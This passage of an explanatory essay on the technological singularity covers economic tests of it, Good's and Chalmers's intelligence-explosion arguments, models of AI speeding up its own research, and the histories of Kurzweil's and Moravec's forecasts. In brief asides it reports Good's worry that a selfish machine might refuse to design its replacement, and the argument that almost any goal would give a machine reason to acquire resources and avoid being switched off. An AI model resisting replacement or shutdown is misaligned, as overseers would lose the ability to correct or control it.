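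If the gaps keep shrinking by that factor, all future gaps together will last about 0.6 times as long as the most recent one. If the last gap on the list is 40 years, the series therefore ends about 24 years after the last event. The early gaps, which span billions of years, help establish the factor, but the end date depends almost entirely on which recent events the compiler includes.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves, had assembled much of the data that Kurzweil used, but he objected that the lists of milestones were too subjective to support Kurzweil's conclusion. People have to decide which events count as equally important, and nobody has a unit for comparing the importance of sexual reproduction and the internet. In 2002, Modis had also fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to his milestones. He preferred the logistic, which implied that the pace of change had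 already peaked and would decline. The technology writer Kevin Kelly added that a chart of this kind appears to accelerate towards the present no matter what era someone draws it in, because people remember more events from recent times than from ancient times.

In 2018 the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to the two series. The curve for the series Kurzweil had used reached infinity in about 2029, and the curve for Panov's in about 2027, almost the same as von Foerster's date. Korotayev took the agreement as evidence of a real regularity in the history of life and civilisation. But he thought the date was most likely a turning point, after which the pace of change would slow down, as population growth already had.

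The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two lists of milestones cover much the same history and both end in the late twentieth century. Their formulas were therefore bound to reach infinity fairly soon after that. If the singular date is 2027, events as important as the industrial revolution should have been arriving within months of each other by late 2026. Advances in AI may belong on such a list, but ranking them will take several decades of hindsight.

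### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who had criticized Forrester's world model, looked for signs of a singularity in ordinary economic statistics. He circulated a first draft in 2015, revised the tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), and published the final version in a journal in 2021.

He argued that cheap computing cannot transform the economy by itself, because people also need things computers don't produce, such as food. Its effect depends on how easily computers can replace everything else, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1, firms use twice as much computing per worker, and its share of their costs stays the same. If it is 1.25, they use 2.4 times as much, and spending on computing rises by 19 per cent relative to wages. If it is 0.5, they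 use only 1.4 times as much, so computing becomes a smaller part of their costs and its economic importance keeps falling, however fast it improves.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25, and capital that became 10 per cent more productive each year. Capital gradually took over production. Since machines were mostly making more machines, growth sped up, and after about 70 years it exceeded the range of his chart. Wages also grew faster and faster, though workers received a shrinking share of total income. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus's singularity therefore differs from Good's in that no machine has to design a better one. Growth also doesn't become infinite at a finite date, so Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth of more than 20 per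 cent a year.

He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly becoming cheaper. American data on 89 kinds of consumption from 1929 to 2012 showed a slight shift away from such goods, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The remaining tests concern production. The first six rows of the table come from the 2017 revision, and the last two come from the forum's summary of the published version.

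| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found for the United States |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No: the ratio fell slowly |
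| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but it would take more than a century to dominate |
| Productivity surges outside the computer industry, even if official figures miss it inside | No broad surge |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Not much, apart from computers |
| Wage growth rises | No: it slowed |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two positive results put it about a hundred years away. For example, growth took off in his simulation when capital's share of income reached 80 per cent, which he calculated would happen in about 2100.

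That estimate assumes capital's share will keep rising at a constant rate, although nothing in Nordhaus's model follows a straight line. In the simulation, capital accumulates faster as growth speeds up, so its share should also rise faster, and 2100 could be much too late. But the share may have risen for reasons that have little to do with computers, such as housing or the way statisticians record income, and Nordhaus didn't claim to know the cause.

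A more serious objection is that national statistics may show nothing unusual until machines pass a threshold. Nordhaus himself gave the example of an aircraft's crew. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output of each pilot, but replacing the last one removes the need for pilots altogether. Similarly, if AI does most of the work of inventing new technology but still needs people for one slow step, that step can limit the pace of invention, and productivity might look ordinary until the year a machine can do it.

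Singularitarians who use this reply also give up some of their own evidence. Hanson and Roodman found their patterns in total output. If total output wouldn't show signs of a sudden change beforehand, its past growth can't be much of a reason to expect one, so the argument has to rest on what machines can do.

Nordhaus's tests are still useful for detecting a gradual takeover by computers, but most of the 2017 figures end between 2012 and 2015, before the current boom in AI. Some of the tests have also become easier to misread. Companies that build data centres add to the stock of information capital whether or not the investment pays off, so a rise in information capital's share would be weak evidence of a takeover. Faster productivity growth in industries that use AI but don't produce it would be much stronger evidence.

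Some recent evidence on productivity points in the opposite direction. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts across countries and periods, not by constant percentages. If productivity rises from 100 to 102 in one year, it later takes a year to rise from 200 to 202, so its growth rate has halved. This is the case in which *b* is −1. They also found that professional forecasts fitted the additive pattern better than the exponential one. If the pattern continues, even steady exponential growth is too optimistic an assumption. But the record comes almost entirely from a time when people did the research, so it can't establish what would happen if machines took over that work.

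## Why do singularitarians expect machines to speed up their own improvement?

Singularitarians expect machines to speed up their own improvement because they expect machines to do the research that improves them. Each improvement would then also add to the supply of research. Herman Kahn and the MIT team left this feedback loop out of their forecasts, which is the sharpest difference between their assumptions and those of the singularitarians.

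### From a lizard to Newton

I. J. Good (1962) published a version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, three years before his well-known 1965 paper. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form. He concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good thought science would then advance far faster than it ever had.

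Good saw two possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead. There might also be a ceiling on machine intelligence, in which case computers would translate languages and write uninspired poetry without setting off an explosion. He thought there was probably no such ceiling. An editor added a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very intelligent machine would make slow progress on them. Economists now try to measure a similar kind of difficulty.

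In the 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once people had built an ultraintelligent machine. That word was too strong, because although a machine that designs better than people do can probably build a machine better than itself, each further improvement might be smaller or take longer than the last.

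Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) added an argument about speed. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it. People can imagine the result, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines that could simulate results much faster than people to leave them as far behind as people had left other animals. He also argued that governments could not stop this, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets it first.

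Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none would "wake up". He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

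### Three premises and their critics

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with three premises, so that critics would have to choose which one to reject. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. (In a post at IEET, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define these terms in a talk. The published paper defines all three.)

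1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine could stop them.

Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

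For the second, he argued that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or train a learning system for longer. Some methods can't be extended. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can produce geniuses by doing it better. A perfect simulation of a brain has the same problem, although researchers might learn enough from it to find another method.

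The third premise, which describes the intelligence explosion, depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The table sets out the main objections as Chalmers described them in the paper and in a later reply to 26 commentaries.

| Step attacked | Critic and objection | Chalmers's answer |
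|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose: no ordinary computer can do what the mind does | AI need not be an ordinary computer |
| Premise 1 | John Searle, Ned Block: a machine that behaves like a person may have no mind | The argument needs only the behaviour |
| Premise 1 | Arkady Plotnitsky: the brain and its evolution may be too complex to copy | A few centuries should be enough |
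| Premises 1 and 2 | Igor Aleksander: designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds | Machine learning and artificial evolution can take another route |
| Some premise, unspecified | Selmer Bringsjord: a computer cannot create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class | Mice and Einstein may belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room |
| Premise 3 | Drew McDermott: the gains may shrink towards a limit | More intelligent systems will find new methods |
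| The condition that nothing intervenes | Jesse Prinz: a disaster will probably come first | Possibly, but the conclusion is conditional |
| The importance of the conclusion | Robin Hanson: rising IQ scores and culture would get there anyway | Not within centuries |
| The measure of intelligence | Daniel Dennett: any human measure will distort what it measures | It will still capture something people care about |

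McDermott came closest to identifying the argument's weak point. If the first machine were 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the next 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, and each later percentage gain half the one before, the machines would keep improving forever. But none would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designers. McDermott's objection didn't refute Chalmers, who had defined each step as an increase of at least a fixed size, but it did show how much Chalmers's argument depended on that definition.

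In his reply, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who said that if people could train a superteacher, better than anyone at teaching teachers, there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people expect one, presumably because better teaching is soon limited by what pupils can learn, so singularitarians need a reason to think that designing software is different.

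### When each doubling gets shorter

Chalmers quoted a short version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines as intelligent as people do the work, the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together take four years.

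Yudkowsky's sum assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. In most industries researchers have to work harder and harder to keep up the same rate of progress. A simple model, based on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, allows for this:

growth rate of software = *k* × (research effort)^*L* ÷ (software level)^*B*

If the software level doubles, engineers can get the same result with half the computing power. *L* measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. *B* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *k* is a constant.

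If research effort stays constant, any positive *B* makes growth slow down. With *B* at 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Software has kept improving quickly partly because the number of human researchers has grown.

Now suppose that AI does the research and that its effort is proportional to the software level, because doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to the software level raised to the power *L* − *B*, which is the general growth equation with *b* = *L* − *B*. Progress accelerates only if *L* is greater than *B*. The table keeps *B* at 1 and starts with a doubling that takes one year.

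| *L* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Takes about 15% longer | 4 years |
| 1.0 | Takes the same time | 1 year |
| 1.2 | Takes about 87% of the time | 3 months |

In the first row, machines do all the research and progress still slows down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Good's "unquestionably" and makes the same objection, that full automation is not enough if ideas become harder to find. In the last row, all the doublings together would take less than eight years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so at some point *L* would have to fall or *B* rise. The model doesn't show how many doublings would happen before then.

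### Estimates of the returns, and the shortage of chips

Economists can estimate the ratio of *L* to *B* from past growth rates. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, the ratio is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. They assume that research effort, which includes staff and the computing they use for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. The ratio is therefore about 1, which is the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

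Other estimates of the ratio fall both above and below 1. Researchers at Forethought, an institute in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a middle value of 1.2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had earlier found ratios above 1 for some kinds of software and a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that AI software improves tenfold a year, which would raise their ratio to about 2.1 if effort still only tripled. Past data are too uncertain to rule out either an intelligence explosion or self-improvement that slows down.

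The simple model also leaves out chips. AI companies test ideas by training models, and Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers but no more chips than it has now might produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

How much this matters depends on how easily companies can substitute thinking for experiments. William Nordhaus asked a similar question about computers and the rest of the economy. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this substitution for AI companies in 2025, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing to see what each adds. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and propose using AI labour in place of human labour,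 or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that better algorithms had helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that difference is inherent to the algorithms, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually find improvements that they couldn't use. But companies were building larger training runs while these algorithms were being developed, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that worked at that size. Researchers who knew that they would get no more chips might look for methods that worked with the chips they had, and find them.

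More capable AI also earns money, which companies can spend on chips. This second loop, through the economy, may remove the bottleneck more slowly than software alone would create it, because building data centres takes time and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Has the loop started?

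METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, says in a note on the economists' work that it wants to forecast how capable AI will become and whether progress will accelerate. Two of its researchers were among the nine who calculated how strong the loop would have to be. They dropped the assumption that AI supplies research effort in proportion to the software level and instead used a rough estimate of how much it actually supplies.

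They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In past data, each doubling of the software level added about 4.5 points. If *L* and *B* are equal, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires research effort to rise by about 15 per cent for each point.

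Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the company's leading model of February 2025. In a survey Anthropic reported in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold productivity gain spread over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling the software level raises research effort by nearly half, so the loop helps but doesn't sustain itself.

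The result depends heavily on the inputs. If software improves tenfold a year and research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. A fourfold gain would pass it, but a twofold gain, at a little over 4 per cent, would still fall short. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues also think that recent points have each added more to research than earlier ones did, so an average over sixteen points may understate the current strength of the loop.

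Most of the other evidence comes from the companies that sell the models.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models to make the ratings |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at choosing what to do next | 50% for models of 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
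| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs its coding models | Grew 100-fold in six months, to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Daily AI spending by the median OpenAI researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Gain in technical workers' productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers, in METR's survey |

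Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that edit whole files. The figures in the table are good evidence that researchers now use AI much more, but weaker evidence about how fast the research is going. Spending is an input, and engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced OpenAI's spending chart, guessed that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to a new model.

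If the 26 per cent measures working time, Claude does its share instantly, and people take as long as ever over the rest, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. This is also self-reported, but it fits the other figures. Machines can take over a good deal of the work before the pace doubles, because the remaining work takes most of the time.

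METR has tested AI research more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further one per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions.

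*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches very quickly, but a person still needs to climb for the rest. This would explain how AI can produce large gains on a new problem but small ones on a problem that experts have worked on for years. The METR test is only one contest with a small model, and a more capable agent could change the result.

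Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for the same reason. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, even if that process no longer needs any computing. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. They think AI will help most where it can easily check its own results, as in mathematics and coding, so abilities in those fields could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Chalmers made a similar point in 2010, noting that an explosion in programming ability matters to other people only to the extent that other abilities rise with it.

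### One runaway project or many

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on their shared blog about how such a takeoff would happen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a comic-book sound effect, used here for an AI suddenly becoming vastly more powerful.

Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI that could improve its own design and overtake the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet people went to the Moon, so a few changes in design had made an enormous difference. He also thought that a machine able to rewrite the part of itself that did the thinking would gain from each improvement in a way that no company or scientist ever had.

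Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements in many places. Companies buy, copy and steal one another's ideas, so a leader rarely gets far ahead. To overtake everyone else, one project would need an insight far more valuable than any in the history of technology. Hanson thought the whole economy might one day double every few weeks, but he expected the acceleration to be spread across many owners who traded a good deal with one another.

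Neither man predicted the next two decades very well. Hanson was right that the leading systems would come from several rival companies with similar methods, large budgets and customers, not from a small team with a secret design. Yudkowsky was closer on the technology. Hanson had expected progress to depend heavily on gathering specific knowledge, but the successful systems learned mostly by general methods. This history doesn't settle their main disagreement, about what happens when AI does most of the research. A company whose software loop sustains itself could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. If progress still depends on chips and revenue, as it has so far, rivals have more time to catch up.

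### What can anyone forecast about life after it?

Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". If he was right, no one can forecast life after it. He said he had only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after machines surpassed human intelligence.

Vinge didn't quite keep to his view that no model works beyond the singularity, because later in the same essay he made claims that would need one. He predicted that the new minds would probably communicate through extremely fast networks, and that they would copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought human extinction was possible. He also argued that a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing or end up like a tape playing on a loop.

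Vinge's claim is easier to defend if it covers only what he called "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind from ours, and not "weak superhumanity", a human mind that runs much faster. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for what it would experience as a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. People can say a fair amount about the weak kind, because they know what human minds want. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), for example, describes the jobs, cities and love affairs of a society of simulated human brains. This doesn't contradict Vinge, as long as Hanson stops before these minds build something much cleverer than themselves.

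People may also be able to foresee a few things about much stronger minds. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor notes that other creatures have survived alongside people by predicting the few human actions that matter to them, without understanding the rest of human life. The contributor suggests that Hanson's reasoning from natural selection might work in the same way. Whatever their goals, minds that copied themselves and gathered resources would tend to become more common. Eric Drexler's argument that settlers can't spread faster than light is a similar forecast because it applies to settlers of any intelligence.

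Such constraints rule out some futures but leave open what life would be like in the others. Forecasters who promise that superintelligent machines will cure every disease, or warn that they will kill everyone, also need a claim about the machines' goals. Some singularitarians argue, for instance, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They may be right, but they can't also appeal to Vinge's horizon whenever a critic questions the details.

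## How do singularitarians put dates on their forecasts?

Singularitarians usually date a forecast by estimating how much of something, such as computing power, a machine needs, then calculating how long the present trend will take to get there from today's level. Over fifty years, this method has changed less than the quantities they measure. They began with the computing power of the human brain, moved on to the computing needed to train an AI system, and now rely heavily on the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

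### The brain and the price of computing

In the classic method, a forecaster estimates how many calculations a brain performs each second, then extends the trend in the price of computing to find the year when that much computing becomes affordable.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers knew fairly well what it does. He reckoned that it detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second.

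In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compared this figure with two others. One simulation of how people locate sounds needed 10^11 calculations per second to do the work of about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again gives 10^14 for the whole brain. Another, of part of the cerebellum, used about 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, or 10^15 for the brain's 10^11 neurons. He then chose 10^16 to be cautious. The estimates agree well, but each is scaled up from a small region and is valid only if the rest of the brain does a similar kind of work. They also cover only the computation needed to reproduce what a region does. Kurzweil thought that simulating the brain's neurons in detail might take 10^19 calculations per second.

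In 2005, $1,000 bought a computer that could do a little over 10^9 calculations per second. On Kurzweil's price curve, the same money would buy 10^16 in 2025. He brought the date forward to about 2020 because specialised chips could do repetitive work a thousand times more cheaply, and because most computers on the internet sat idle. He allowed roughly another decade for the software, and expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has also claimed that an AI will by then do "everything that any human being can do", which is a much stronger claim.

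Kurzweil reached the date of 2045 by a separate calculation. He assumed that people would be spending $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030. If $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, a year's new computers will provide 10^26, about as much as 10 billion human brains. He did not think this would change human life enough to count as the singularity. He chose 2045 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which would give a year's new computers a billion times the power of all human brains.

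AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs Kurzweil's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It finds no clear reason why the Singularity should come when machines reach a billion times human capacity rather than when they match it. It also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers made in one year with all living brains, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

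The calculation also requires computing to improve much faster than Kurzweil usually claimed. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings. For these to fit between about 2032 and 2045, the computing that $1,000 buys has to double every five months. At one doubling a year, the rate he normally quoted, they would take until about 2062.

### What an error in the brain estimate costs

Kurzweil argued that his forecast didn't depend on an accurate estimate of the brain's computing power. If his estimate was 1,000 times too low, he wrote, the singularity would come only about eight years later. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the delay depends on how long each doubling takes.

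| Brain estimate too low by | Delay according to Kurzweil | Delay if computing doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | About 8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million times | About 15 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion times | About 21 years | 30 years | 60 years |

If the brain needed 10^19 calculations per second instead of 10^16, the hardware date would therefore move from 2025 to 2033 by his reckoning, or to 2045 with a doubling every two years, the pace Gordon Moore settled on for chips.

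Kurzweil's delays are shorter because he expected the doublings to speed up. He called this the law of accelerating returns and explained it in a 2001 essay. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reported that computer speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year when he wrote.

The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives the law from two assumptions. The computing that a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing available. Together these give exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. He fitted a curve of this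 kind to twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^(*t*/100) − 11)

Here *t* is the number of years since 1900. The curve reaches the capacity of one human brain in about 2023 and of all human brains in about 2049. One of these dates is a few years earlier than the corresponding date in Kurzweil's main text, and the other is a few years later. Kurzweil noticed that a slightly stronger feedback would make knowledge infinite at a finite date, but he rejected that version because matter and energy appear to be finite.

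The derivation assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Kurzweil considered this conservative, since inventions multiply one another's effects. But if ideas also get harder to find, the same amount of computing will add less and less knowledge.

### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave an unusually candid account of how his own forecasts had changed.

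| When he made the forecast | Computing needed (operations per second) | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | In about ten years, from a project on the scale of the Moon landings |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | In a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for *Robot* | 10^14 | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

He moved his date about 45 years later, while his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold. In the 1970s he had calculated that transistors became 100 times cheaper every decade, so the higher estimate explains only about ten years of the delay. Most of the rest comes from a change of budget. He first imagined a government spending a few billion dollars on one machine, and later somebody buying one for $1,000. At the same rate, prices would take a little over three decades to fall that far.

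In 1998, Moravec explained why he no longer expected anyone to pay for a bigger machine. The best supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of a brain's computing power, but he saw no reason to tie up $20 million of equipment to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. But he also noted in the same paper that robots, unlike animals, can copy what one of them has learned, and he imagined factories training software on machines 1,000 times more powerful than the robots that would use it. A company that can sell millions of copies can therefore afford a very expensive original, and AI companies now follow this principle when they train their models.

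Cheap hardware was only part of Moravec's forecast. *Rise of the Robots* predicts that robots will start to rival human intelligence in 2050, about two decades after computers become cheap enough.

### Objections to the curve

In *Googling the Future*, the philosopher David Horner rejected the whole method. He accused Kurzweil of ignoring the limits on growth and of turning a trend that might be "temporary, local and limited" into a principle of history. He also called technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent", which goes too far, because people who build power stations or train doctors have to make some assumption about the next thirty years. But computer chips are a good example of the temporary trends he complained about.

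For decades, engineers could make a transistor smaller and run it faster without making the chip hotter. When Kurzweil published his book, they widely expected this to end, and they knew that the wires between transistors were delaying signals more and more in fast processors. Progress had recently been very rapid, partly because companies were racing to beat the industry's published schedule. Somebody who understood these causes had reason to expect slower doublings, while somebody who looked only at the curve could expect faster ones. Kurzweil mentioned that heat was pushing Intel towards putting several processors on one chip, but he treated this as a solution, although it helps only with work that a programmer can split into many pieces, such as training neural networks.

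Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can also mislead forecasters. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, experienced engineers published many articles on why chips were about to stop improving. Research laboratories already had solutions, and progress sped up. Herman Kahn had defended extrapolation with much the same argument. But Moravec also dismissed new warnings, from 1996, that progress might last only another decade. About a decade later, processor speeds did stop rising quickly, although chips kept improving in other ways.

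When people pointed out that exponential growth always ends, Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve but argued that another replaces it. Computing had already gone from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. He also thought the final limit was very far away, citing a physicist's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could in theory perform 5 × 10^50 operations per second. A distant limit leaves room for growth but doesn't show how fast it will be, and five successive technologies are weak evidence that a sixth will arrive on time.

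Interviewers asked Kurzweil how he could predict technology in general when nobody could predict a single project. He compared technology to a gas, because nobody can follow one molecule but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very reliably. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a handful of companies make most advanced chips and plan around the trend, whereas a forecast has no effect on the enormous number of molecules in a gas.

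He also liked to say that the world was approaching the "knee" of the curve, where slow growth turns into an explosion. An exponential curve has no such point, and where it seems to take off depends on where the chart ends. If something doubles every year, a chart that ends in 2045 looks almost flat until about 2040, when the curve is at only 3 per cent of its final height. On a chart that ends in 2025, the same curve seems to take off in 2020. This weakens Kurzweil's rhetoric more than his dates, which he worked out from amounts of computing and not from the look of the curve.

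### Where the software comes from

A computer as powerful as a brain would still need a program, which Kurzweil planned to get by studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen regions, and he expected effective models of every region by the mid-2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with understanding. Researchers might collect exponentially more data while their insight into the brain grew much more slowly, as had happened with the genome. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years, so he could not show that it would keep up with the hardware.

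Moravec had a different reason for thinking that software would follow. He observed that AI programs tended to improve as soon as researchers got faster computers. For example, when computers ran at 10 million instructions per second, programmers wrote rules by hand for recognising printed letters. At 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and they soon worked better than those that used hand-written rules.

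In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 but gave an explanation closer to Moravec's. He argued that neural networks, an old idea, began to work well once computing was cheap enough to train large ones. This is a better reply than the one he gave in 2005, since the most successful AI systems learned from text and images rather than from models of the brain. But he still has no way to calculate the delay between the hardware and the mind, and his original allowance of a decade was a guess.

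### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for creating the software by estimating the computing needed to train a mind, rather than just to run one, as Kurzweil and Moravec had done. Training a modern AI system takes vastly more computing than the system uses to answer a question.

Nobody knew how much training would be enough, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. Some were estimates of the computing needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain on tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. Longer tasks take more computing per lesson. An extreme anchor was all the computation done by the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms to get a probability for every year,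 with a median in the early 2050s.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concluded that Ajeya Cotra had been right about a good deal, including the boom in data centres, but badly wrong about algorithms. She had expected them to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. With smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that the effective computing available for training grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast. If the largest training run has to grow a trillionfold, that takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

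Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative AI, since researchers could not yet test their ideas on one directly. She also warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those now popular. One critic, Marius Hobbhahn, pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the most uncertain quantities, so the final answer left out their uncertainty.

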